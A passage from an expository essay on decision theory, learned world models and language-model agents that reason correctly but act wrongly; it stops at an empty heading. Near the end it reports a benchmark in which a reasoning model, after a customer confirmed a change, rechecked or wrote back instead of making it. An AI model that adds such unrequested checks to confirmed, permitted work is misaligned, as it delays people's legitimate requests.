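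*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent problem without Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he understands how Alice reasons.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is always 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. Hiding the low card makes her worse off this time, but never showing her card is the better policy. Poker players face the same problem when they try to keep their bets from revealing their hands.

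### Updateless and functional decision theory

An agent can choose policies systematically. Wei Dai proposed a way to do this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, and it became known as updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version in symbols. The agent considers every function f that assigns an action to each possible observation and calculates

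EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability that history E occurs if the agent uses f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the function f∗ with the highest expected utility. When it observes X, it does f∗(X).

In counterfactual mugging, the plan to pay after tails has an expected value of 4,950 and the plan to refuse has one of 0, so the agent pays. When the agent learns that the coin landed tails, it carries out the part of the plan for tails. It doesn't recalculate the plan's value without the heads case, which is why the theory is called updateless. The absent-minded driver would similarly follow the plan he made in the bar.

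Yudkowsky and Soares propose a related theory, functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares defend in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). An agent's decision procedure is a function that takes beliefs and goals and gives an action. Functional decision theorists ask which output of that function would have the best results, taking into account every place the function is computed.

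Their analogy is two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if you suppose that one gives a different answer to 6,288 + 1,048, you should suppose that the other does too. Likewise, a predictor who accurately models the agent's reasoning will reach the same result she does, so when she imagines taking both boxes, she should imagine that he predicted it and left the opaque box empty. A lesion doesn't model her reasoning, so she can imagine smoking without imagining a higher risk of cancer. She therefore takes one box and smokes, a combination that neither the causal nor the usual evidential theory allows.

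### Objections and replies

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects to the theory with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor put the bomb there because he predicted that she would take the right box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she will never meet another one.

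If the agent's function had produced "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb. According to functional decision theory, she should therefore take the left box, even though she will burn. MacAskill thinks this breaks the basic rule that an agent who knows exactly what each action will bring should choose the one with the best result.

Demski argues in a reply below the essay that we should judge the choice by its expected utility before the agent sees the boxes. Taking the right box always costs $100, while a policy of taking the left one leads to death only once in 10²⁴ cases. The left box is therefore the better policy unless death is at least as bad for the agent as losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski thinks this calculation suits Bomb because the problem's description includes a predictor who could have acted differently. MacAskill can accept the arithmetic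 but denies that it matters to someone who is looking at the bomb.

Another commenter points out that the case doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, it would have taken the free left box. A real agent who sees a bomb must then be facing a rare mistake by the predictor, and the updateless choice is to take the right box. The objection therefore works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

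MacAskill also asks whether judging by earlier probabilities would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then learns she prefers hummus should choose hummus. Demski agrees that she should, because the best policy is to choose whichever filling she turns out to like. Updateless agents ignore a fact only when responding to it would make the whole policy worse.

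In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives a more ordinary version of the same objection. A blackmailer who predicts people very well threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never face such a threat again. Functional decision theorists say you should refuse, since people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks that reason is irrelevant once you have been threatened. He admits that neither side can prove its view from premises that both accept.

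Supporters of the theory say that agents who follow it end up better off, but this depends on which agents we compare. Those who pay do better among people who face the blackmailer, though those who would refuse may do better among everyone he might have threatened. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* reports the philosopher Greene's proposal to judge decision theories by their success. If we apply it to dispositions, the best theory recommends taking one box even when both are transparent. But causal theorists reject the assumption that a successful disposition makes each resulting act rational.

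Schwarz adds that functional decision theory doesn't always produce the most successful disposition either. Suppose having a child would make you miserable, but you believe your father faced the same choice and used the same theory. If the theory recommended not having children, you might never have existed. You would rather exist in misery than not exist, so under the theory you should have the child, even though this can't affect your father's choice. Someone who follows causal decision theory would remain childless and have a better life.

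He would instead design a successful agent by giving a causal agent different utilities. A proud person who would rather suffer than submit will refuse a blackmailer on causal grounds, and someone who cares about her partner in crime may stay silent. Such an agent gets many of the benefits of choosing by policy, but would still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

Functional decision theory's account of prediction is also incomplete. MacAskill notes that a predictor could do better than chance by knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. This predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's reasoning, so functional decision theorists should apparently treat the correlation like the lesion and take both boxes. There may also be no fact about whether two machines compute the same function. If a foreign calculator puts a minus sign before every positive answer, it may be computing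 a different function or using the sign to mean "positive". Demski answers that the theory was meant to cover several proposals, and that one of them, updateless decision theory, has a clear standard in single-player games, where an agent can compare whole policies without deciding which other machines are running its reasoning.

MacAskill prefers to assess acts and character separately. Defecting against someone may be the right act even when the right character to have is a cooperative one. This keeps the verdicts of causal decision theory and explains why people should prepare for predictors. But an agent with the right character will cooperate, and on this view her act is wrong.

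*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse. It proposes treating the reason to pay as cooperation with one's past self. Someone could then keep causal decision theory and decide separately how much that cooperation is worth.

### A model that contains the agent

In these problems, someone else predicts the agent's choice. A complete world model would describe the agent too, so she could try to use it to predict her choice herself.

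Some agents can't be told a correct prediction of their own action. Suppose an agent always takes $5 if she hears that she will take $10, and $10 if she hears that she will take $5. Her behaviour follows a simple rule, but no prediction announced to her can be right. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the broader claim that even full information about a free agent and her situation may not be enough to predict what she does.

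An agent that can correctly predict its own choice may face a different difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent's world model takes the action as an input, there is no problem, because the model predicts that taking the $10 bill yields $10. But if the model contains the agent's own program, the action is already a fact inside the model, and the agent has to work out what would happen if that fact were different.

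Their example is an agent that knows its own code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent follows this program:

- Search for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y".
- If a proof turns up with x greater than y, take $5.
- If the search ends without one, take $10.

It seems that the agent should find no such proof and take $10. But in formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the whole statement is true whatever B is, and logicians call it vacuously true. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

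1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the agent can find.
2. The agent finds it and, since 5 is more than 0, takes $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this itself, because it has both programs.
6. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any system of this kind that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
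7. S is therefore provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes $5.

The agent takes $5 because it has proved "If the agent takes $10, it gets nothing", which is true only because the agent takes $5. "If the agent takes $10, it gets $10" is also true, but the agent's program acts on the first suitable proof it finds. A longer search doesn't help, because it leads the agent to the proof that taking $10 would pay nothing.

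Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. In one, the agent looks at the shortest proofs first and takes whichever bill they show to be worth more. This works in the simple universe, where it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the universe's program is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be the shorter one.

Uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the case where it does face it. Another agent might be sure that it will turn left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then expects turning right to be disastrous, because it would turn right only if it were damaged. If it always turns left for this reason, it never finds out that the right-hand path was fine.

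An evidential agent that is certain of its choice can't calculate the expected value of the alternative. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is sure to take the $5. The probability of getting $10 given that it takes $10 is P(takes $10 and gets $10) / P(takes $10), which is 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the evidential rule leaves out actions with probability zero, so an agent following it would never compare the two bills.

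A better repair is to make the agent occasionally act at random, at times it can't predict. Over many similar problems, it will then learn that taking $10 pays $10. But an occasional random act can have different results from a policy. Suppose an applicant for a job as a security guard meets an interviewer who can read her code. A rare random theft might have no consequences, because the interviewer can't predict it or doesn't count it against her. An applicant whose policy is to steal won't get the job, but if she has learned about theft only from those random trials, she will wrongly expect the policy to have no consequences either.

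Functional decision theory has a similar difficulty. If the agent's function outputs "one box", then "the function outputs two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from it. Schwarz points out that the opaque box would then be both empty and full of money. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of reasoning from such impossible assumptions, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They note that mathematicians manage to reason about unproved claims that may turn out to be false.

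The example shows that nobody has a general definition of what would happen if an agent did something its model shows it won't do, even when the choice is this easy. Demski and Garrabrant aren't predicting that intelligent machines will choose the smaller bill. People who know that they will take the $10 still manage to take it.

### Predicting a choice while making it

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to her own options while she is choosing between them, which would avoid the problem. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi bases his argument on bets.

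Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee. While she is deciding, someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she chooses tea. At any price below $10, she can profit by buying the ticket and choosing tea. If the fair price of a bet measures her credence, she must be certain that she will choose tea. But if she is certain, Levi argues, coffee is no longer a serious possibility and she has only one option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice, leaving a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

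The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that an agent who doubts whether she will choose tea may be unwilling to pay so much for the ticket. Levi replies that if she is in control, she can simply buy the ticket and choose tea, and if she isn't, she isn't deliberating. This answers the objection but exposes a weakness in the test, because a bet on something she controls shows what she is willing to do, which may differ from her belief, before the offer, about what she would do.

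Levi allows that an agent could have credences about what she will choose without contradicting herself, but thinks they are useless for deciding. To compare tea with coffee, she needs to know what each will be like, and her probability of choosing tea doesn't help her compare them.

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the thesis that people can't have credences about what they will choose while they are deliberating. In one example, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether his wife will worry. Hájek also finds it odd that other people could predict his choice when he could not, since he usually knows more about his own intentions than they do.

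Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps in credence are common. An airport arrivals board briefly shows no time for a flight while it refreshes. Similarly, a detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it has no settled credence while she thinks through new evidence. An agent who is making up her mind is in a similar position. Her credence is suspended while an onlooker's is not, because she has better access to her own thoughts. Liu and Price accept that one could still call the detective's old 75 per cent a credence, and they think much of the dispute is about how to use the word.

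Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, argues that an agent can be certain what it will choose and still make the choice. She distinguishes whether you will do something, which evidence about your habits helps answer, from whether to do it, which depends on the advantages of acting. Answering the first question never answers the second, but you can hold both answers at once.

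In one of her examples, you pay neuroscientists to make sure that you decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning you wake early and decide to stay on the couch, though you remain confident that the scientists will change your mind. At 7:30 you think again and decide to go. You can make that decision without first losing your confidence that you would make it.

Hieronymi argues that Levi's kind of worry confuses being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. A genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever you do, so the outcome is uncertain but you have nothing to decide. You may be certain that you will marry your partner, yet the marriage still depends on your decision. If an option is available whenever the outcome depends on your choice, certainty doesn't remove the alternatives. Levi's argument requires a stricter test, under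 which an option must also be compatible with everything you fully believe.

Predictions about oneself can even help in deciding what to do. Professor Procrastinate has good reason to write a review but knows he will never finish it, so Hieronymi thinks he should decline the invitation. By the same reasoning, an agent that would waste a later opportunity should take a smaller reward now. But expecting to reveal a friend's secret eventually doesn't justify revealing it today to impress people, although it might if an early disclosure would do the friend less harm.

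Hieronymi's distinction helps explain what goes wrong in the five-and-ten problem. A person who is certain that she will take $10 can still decide to take it because $10 is more than $5, and this reason doesn't depend on her prediction. The program has no such reason, since its estimate of what taking $10 would bring comes from a proof that works only because it takes $5. Hieronymi assumes that people can assess an option they are sure to reject, and Demski and Garrabrant ask how to build an agent that can do the same.

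## Learned models in which more accuracy brings worse decisions

A robot or a game-playing program often has to learn its world model from data, and a learned model is only approximately right. Making the model more accurate doesn't always lead to better actions, much as a frost forecast with a better Brier score can be worth less to a particular grower.

Suppose an agent can take action a, which is really worth 10, or action b, which is worth 9. It has one of two models.

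| | Value of a | Value of b | Largest error | Action chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 9 | | a | 0 |
| First model | 9.4 | 9.6 | 0.6 | b | 1 |
| Second model | 20 | 5 | 10 | a | 0 |

The first model is far more accurate, but the agent does better with the second because the agent only needs to know which action is worth more. An error that raises both values equally doesn't change which action ranks higher, but small errors in opposite directions can.

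Accuracy still limits how much the agent can lose. If both estimates are within 0.5 of the truth, half the difference between the actions' true values, the agent can't prefer b. In general, an agent whose estimates are all within e of the true values loses at most 2e. But this limit depends on errors in the values of actions, and a small error in a world model's prediction of the next state can become a large error in value.

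### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002 to measure this effect. In the version that *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves, every policy π satisfies

|V_π − V̂_π| ≤ 2γεR / (1 − γ)²

Here V_π is the policy's value in the real environment, V̂_π is its value in the model, and R is the largest possible reward. The model's error, ε, is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states, after any action in any state.

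The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. It appears squared because the model can go wrong at any of those steps, and each mistake can affect all the rewards that follow. The lemma covers only one policy at a time. An agent may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one, so its regret can be up to twice the bound.

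Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step but has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently after each step. The agent's model is correct except that it leaves out breakdowns, so ε is 0.01. The agent could instead choose a safe option that gives a reward of 0.7 per step forever.

| Discount factor | Machine, in the model | Machine, in reality | Safe option | Lemma's bound on the error |
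|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 70 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 700 | 19,980 |

The agent always chooses the machine, which is the right choice only in the first row. In the other two rows, the bound is larger than any total the agent could earn, so it guarantees nothing. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original bound is quite loose and replaces it with the tightest one possible. But even the tightest bound must cover this machine, whose value the model overstates by about 50 out of 100 when the discount factor is 0.99.

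*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that ε is the largest error over all states and actions, which is hard to measure. A second version of the lemma uses the error on the data the agent has collected, but the bound still grows with the square of the horizon. According to the survey, this is why some researchers limit a learned model to short simulations, usually fewer than ten steps.

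### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem in how researchers build such agents. They usually train a model to maximise likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed next states, and then use it to choose actions that maximise reward. The training gives no extra weight to the predictions that affect the reward most.

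Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to data from expert performances tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data from the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship to reward.

The researchers also tried to make one cart-pole model worse for choosing actions without lowering its likelihood. The agent earned a reward of 176 with the original model. They searched for changes to the model's last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of its parameters, and got the reward down to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that a model can have a high likelihood and still lead to poor decisions. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary training, which doesn't search for such failures.

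As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to prediction errors near the path an expert would follow, and agents then learned the task from less data. But the method requires knowing a good path in advance. Agents also did worse when the training data stayed too close to that path, because their models were unreliable away from it.

*Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which nobody tampers with the model. An agent must walk ten steps to the right along a hallway, losing 1 with each step. If a status light is at full brightness when the agent reaches the end, the agent wins a prize and can earn 3 per step. Two other lights then come on.

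The status light follows a fixed pattern that depends on its last two readings, but the model uses only the latest one, so it can't predict when the agent will win. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is that each prize light will be at one third of full brightness, which the real lights never are. The agent treats anything below half as off, so it never wins the prize in its simulations. When it plans five steps ahead, it never learns to go right. An agent with no model learns to collect the prize, and one with a perfect model learns faster.

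Using probabilities instead of averages doesn't solve the problem. A second model gives each light a one-third chance of coming on and treats the lights as independent, so it predicts a one-ninth chance of winning. With ten prize lights, the predicted chance would fall to 1 in 59,049, although the task is the same. Talvitie and colleagues had more success with an agent that calculates the range of results its model allows and relies on the model less when that range is wide.

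### When a wrong model is good enough

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, worked out when planning with an inaccurate model still gives the best policy. One sufficient condition is that

E[V∗(s′)] − Ê[V∗(s′)] = Δ

for every state and action. The first term is the average optimal value of the next state in reality, the second is the average according to the model, and Δ is a constant. The model can therefore misjudge the future by any amount, provided that it does so equally after every action in every state. They also give a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient. It amounts to requiring that the same action comes out best in each state.

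A model can meet the first condition even if it leaves out chance. For example, if an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, a model that always predicts a state worth 5 meets the condition.

A model that predicts the average outcome correctly can still lead to bad decisions. In one example from Anand and colleagues, an agent manages a battery, buying energy at a price of 2 and selling it at 1. Local supply and demand also move the charge up or down at random by as much as 5 per cent of capacity, and the agent incurs a heavy penalty if the charge would go below empty or above full. The model predicts the average next charge exactly, so it implies that the agent can safely sell everything. Doing so would actually incur the penalty about half the time, so the agent should keep a reserve. Anand and colleagues found that the policy based on the model differed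 significantly from the best one.

Predicting the average works well when the aim is to keep a system close to a target and the system behaves smoothly near that target. This helps explain why engineers have controlled many machines with simple models.

The condition is hard to use directly because it contains V∗, the optimal value function, which planning is meant to find. Anand and colleagues suggest training a model for accuracy first and then adjusting it according to the rewards the agent earns with it.

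Inaccurate models can also help an agent learn faster. Saleh, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Should Models Be Accurate?* that if several states have the same value and lead to the same places, a model can treat them as one. The agent then learns all their values in a single update.

The researchers tested a more radical version in a small grid where wind blows an agent from one side to the other. The rewards at the far side changed every 300 trips. They trained a model to invent experiences that would help the agent predict its rewards, whether or not those experiences could really happen. Over the last 600 of 15,000 trips, this agent predicted rewards better than one that practised on real experiences, even when the researchers removed from the other agent's practice the experiences that the changes had made misleading. The agent only predicted rewards and never chose an action, so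 the experiment is evidence about learning, not decisions.

### Value equivalence and MuZero

Researchers can avoid objective mismatch by training a model to predict only what affects value. A model is value-equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if, for every policy and function in the set, a one-step Bellman update gives the same result in the model as in the real environment. The model can ignore everything else, such as the colour of the walls where a robot delivers coffee.

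This becomes a disadvantage when the goal changes. Suppose the robot can reach the kitchen by two equally long routes, one of which passes the mail room. If the robot is rewarded only for coffee, a value-equivalent model can treat the routes as identical. If its owner then starts rewarding it for collecting mail, the model can't show which route to take. A robot with an accurate model of the building could work out a new plan at once. A model that is value-equivalent for every value function would have to give the correct probability of every next state, so it would be an accurate model.

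DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known program based on this idea. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched ahead using the true rules of each game. MuZero learns a model that predicts rewards, values and MuZero's own likely moves instead of the next screen or board position. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and set records on Atari video games.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such a model can evaluate unfamiliar policies. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on cart-pole, 30 on a simulated moon landing and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted short-term rewards accurately when the agent behaved as usual, but their errors grew as they predicted further ahead and were larger for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to take. In cart-pole and the moon landing, models from early in training gave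 very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later.

This limits what an agent can discover by planning. MuZero normally concentrates its search on moves to which its policy network assigns high probability. He et al. removed this guidance and replaced the learned estimates of later values with random simulated play. Search with the learned model then failed completely in the moon landing task and Breakout. It worked to some extent in cart-pole, but much less well than search with the true rules.

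The guidance therefore saves time and also keeps the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model is most accurate. An agent can play very well this way, but it may fail to identify a much better policy that is unlike its own. These experiments changed the policy and kept the goal the same, so they don't measure how well MuZero would perform with a new goal.

### Tests of video world models

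Many recent world models generate video of what a robot would see after an action. Researchers often judge these models by how realistic the video looks, but realism may have little to do with usefulness. In a closed-loop test, an agent instead uses the model to choose an action, takes it, observes the result and plans again. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey from May 2026, notes that small errors can build up in this process until control fails.

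*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports closed-loop tests in simulated buildings and with a simulated robot arm. The agent proposed several plans, used a video model to simulate each, and carried out the one with the best predicted result. The table gives success rates for identifying a partly hidden object, finding the place shown in a photograph, and moving objects with the arm. SVD and Wan2.1 are general video generators with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters respectively. The extra training used examples of what the agent saw after particular actions.

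| World model | Identifying objects | Finding a place | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| SVD | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| SVD with extra training | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1 with extra training | 62.6% | 45.1% | Not reported |

The small generator with extra training did better than the large one without it. Running about 11 simulations per episode instead of 3 also raised the agent's success at identifying objects with the trained SVD model from 53 to 61 per cent. How much a world model helped the arm depended on what proposed the arm's plans. In the table, a general model that interprets images and text proposed them, and the best world model added only four successes in 200 attempts. When a weaker policy proposed the plans, the trained SVD model raised the arm's success rate from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent, about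 what the general model achieved without a world model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual quality matters less than controllability, or how reliably the video follows the agent's actions. They measured controllability by comparing the predicted images with what the agent saw. This is a form of accuracy, and close to what a world model is supposed to provide, so their results are evidence against judging models by attractive pictures but not against making them accurate. Extra training generally helped, but the best score for identifying objects, 64.8 per cent, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that hadn't received any.

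*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rated 14 models by averaging 16 measures of video quality. The average correlated 0.825 with people's ratings of the videos but only 0.36 with success when a robot used the models to plan. The second figure is uncertain because the planning tests covered only six models and two tasks. All six planned badly. The best successfully adjusted a bottle 20 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a standard robot policy.

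A model can also help researchers compare policies without running each one on a real robot. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success rates across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models. Ctrl-World, which scored 0.33, had agreed closely with a simulator in tests by Shang and colleagues, so a model that ranks one group of policies well may rank another badly.

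ProWorld's predictions are still too optimistic for weak policies. The line that best fits its results is

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

with both rates in per cent. A policy that always fails in reality would have a predicted success rate of 10.5 per cent. Before the researchers added examples of failed attempts to the training data, it would have been 18.4 per cent. But if all the predictions lay exactly on this line, the policy with the highest predicted rate would always be the best one, just as the agent with estimates of 20 and 5 chose correctly.

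### Agents with many goals

An agent with a single goal can do well with a very inaccurate model. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs a more accurate model to achieve a wide variety of goals that take several steps. Anyone who can observe the choices such an agent makes when given different goals can work out an approximate world model from them.

In their theorem, a goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For goals up to depth n, where n is more than 1, the error in the recovered probability P of any transition is at most

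√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, this gives:

| Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

The first bound is useless because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. The last row shows that even an agent that fails often must reflect the environment accurately if it can pursue long enough goals.

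The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a lamp with probability 0.3. The agent must press a red or blue button and then pull the lever 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds when the lamp comes on at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds when the lamp comes on more than k times. A perfect agent presses blue when k is below 30 and red when k is 30 or more. An observer who sees where it switches can estimate the probability as 30/100.

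The recovered model can still be poor for rare events. At depth 101 with no failures, the error bound for a transition with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem's guarantee didn't apply to their agents, because the agents failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered models still fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula.

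The theorem doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but not how likely it is. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can't use such an agent's policy to place any useful limits on the transition probabilities, even if the agent always chooses perfectly.

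Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the main theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. The agent's failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons would fail at most half the time, yet you could learn nothing about the lamp from its choices.

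The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the real states and the agent can achieve them without knowing that it has. The agent needs to know the probabilities only to make its first choice. After that it can move at random, since it will eventually reach every state and there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if there were such a penalty. It does fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes, because an agent that always observes the same thing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the real states.

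## Language-model agents that read the facts correctly and act wrongly

Some language-model agents choose badly even though they answer questions about their situation correctly. A few work out the best action in writing and then take a different one, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap.

### Calculating the best button and pressing another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between knowing and acting with a bandit task, named after slot machines. An agent is in a room with several coloured buttons. Each press gives a random reward, and each button has its own average reward, which the agent doesn't know. Its goal is to get the largest total reward from 50 presses, so it must use some of them to find out which buttons have higher averages.

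A standard method for such tasks is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. It scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent presses it more. A button that the agent has never pressed has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once. In one example from Schmied and colleagues, the bonus after n presses is √(1/n):

| Button | Presses so far | Average reward | Score |
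|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Red | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | −0.91 |
| Yellow and orange | 0 | Unknown | Infinite |

The algorithm would press yellow or orange next. The greedy choice is green, which has the highest score among the buttons already tried.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It correctly identified the button with the highest score 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time and made the greedy choice 58 per cent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64 per cent). The researchers counted a choice as greedy only if it wasn't also the best one, so each greedy choice after a correct calculation passed over an untried button that the model had just identified as the best.

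The model had a goal and a decision rule and had done the computation. It could also choose well among buttons it had tried. When the researchers made it press every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB algorithm.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune two smaller versions of the model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its reasoning and chose a button, and the training strengthened the reasoning and choices that earned more. Regret fell for both models, and the share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised that share from about 50 to 70 per cent.

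The researchers compared calculations with choices only in the 27-billion-parameter model, so lower regret in the smaller models is just indirect evidence that training narrows the gap. They also fine-tuned the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models with a method that needs less memory, but this didn't improve the models' decisions enough.

Agents that search scientific papers for answers can also reason correctly and then act wrongly. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how a model may correctly infer that the answer is probably in a different section, yet repeat the same search. To narrow this gap between reasoning and action, they trained small models to draft a plan and then follow it. The models became more efficient without becoming less accurate, but efficiency does not directly measure the gap.

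### Asking about the facts and the action separately

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, looked for the same gap in a much wider range of tasks. They compared seventeen fast systems, which score a list of possible actions without writing any reasoning, with GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The 19,663 test states came from text-based household and cooking games, customer-service cases, web browsing, coding and other tasks.

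In each state, the researchers asked a system what to do next and asked it factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded, what the agent was carrying, or whether a policy allowed a certain action. The system answered each question without seeing the others, so its factual answers couldn't help it choose an action.

For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 per cent of wrong actions occurred in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The table shows four systems from across the range, with figures as percentages. JEV is a commercial system from TypeSafe AI.

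| System | Right action | Wrong action, all facts right | Wrong action, some fact wrong | Share of wrong actions with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 49 |
| JEV | 76.3 | 17.3 | 6.4 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.1 | 15.3 | 3.6 | 81 |
| GPT-6.1 | 88.4 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 85 |

Better systems make this kind of error less often, in 15.3 per cent of states for Gemma-4-31B and 9.9 per cent for GPT-6.1. Its share of all errors, shown in the last column, rises because errors that involve a misread fact fall faster. From Kev-9B to GPT-6.1, those errors fall by a factor of eleven, while errors with all the facts right fall by about half.

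Some of the remaining errors were actions just as good as the listed answer. In three of the games, the researchers could calculate exactly how many extra steps each action would lead to. When GPT-6.1 read the facts correctly but chose an action marked wrong, that action was equally good in 34 per cent of cases in one game, 64 per cent in another and 96 per cent in the third.

In the customer-service cases, GPT-6.1 lost marks for caution. When a customer had just confirmed a change, the model often wrote back or checked the records again instead of making the change. The benchmark counts this as a mistake because its correct answers come from conversations that ended successfully without the extra check. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong booking would be compared with a short delay, so this may be a difference in utilities.

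### Failures to combine facts

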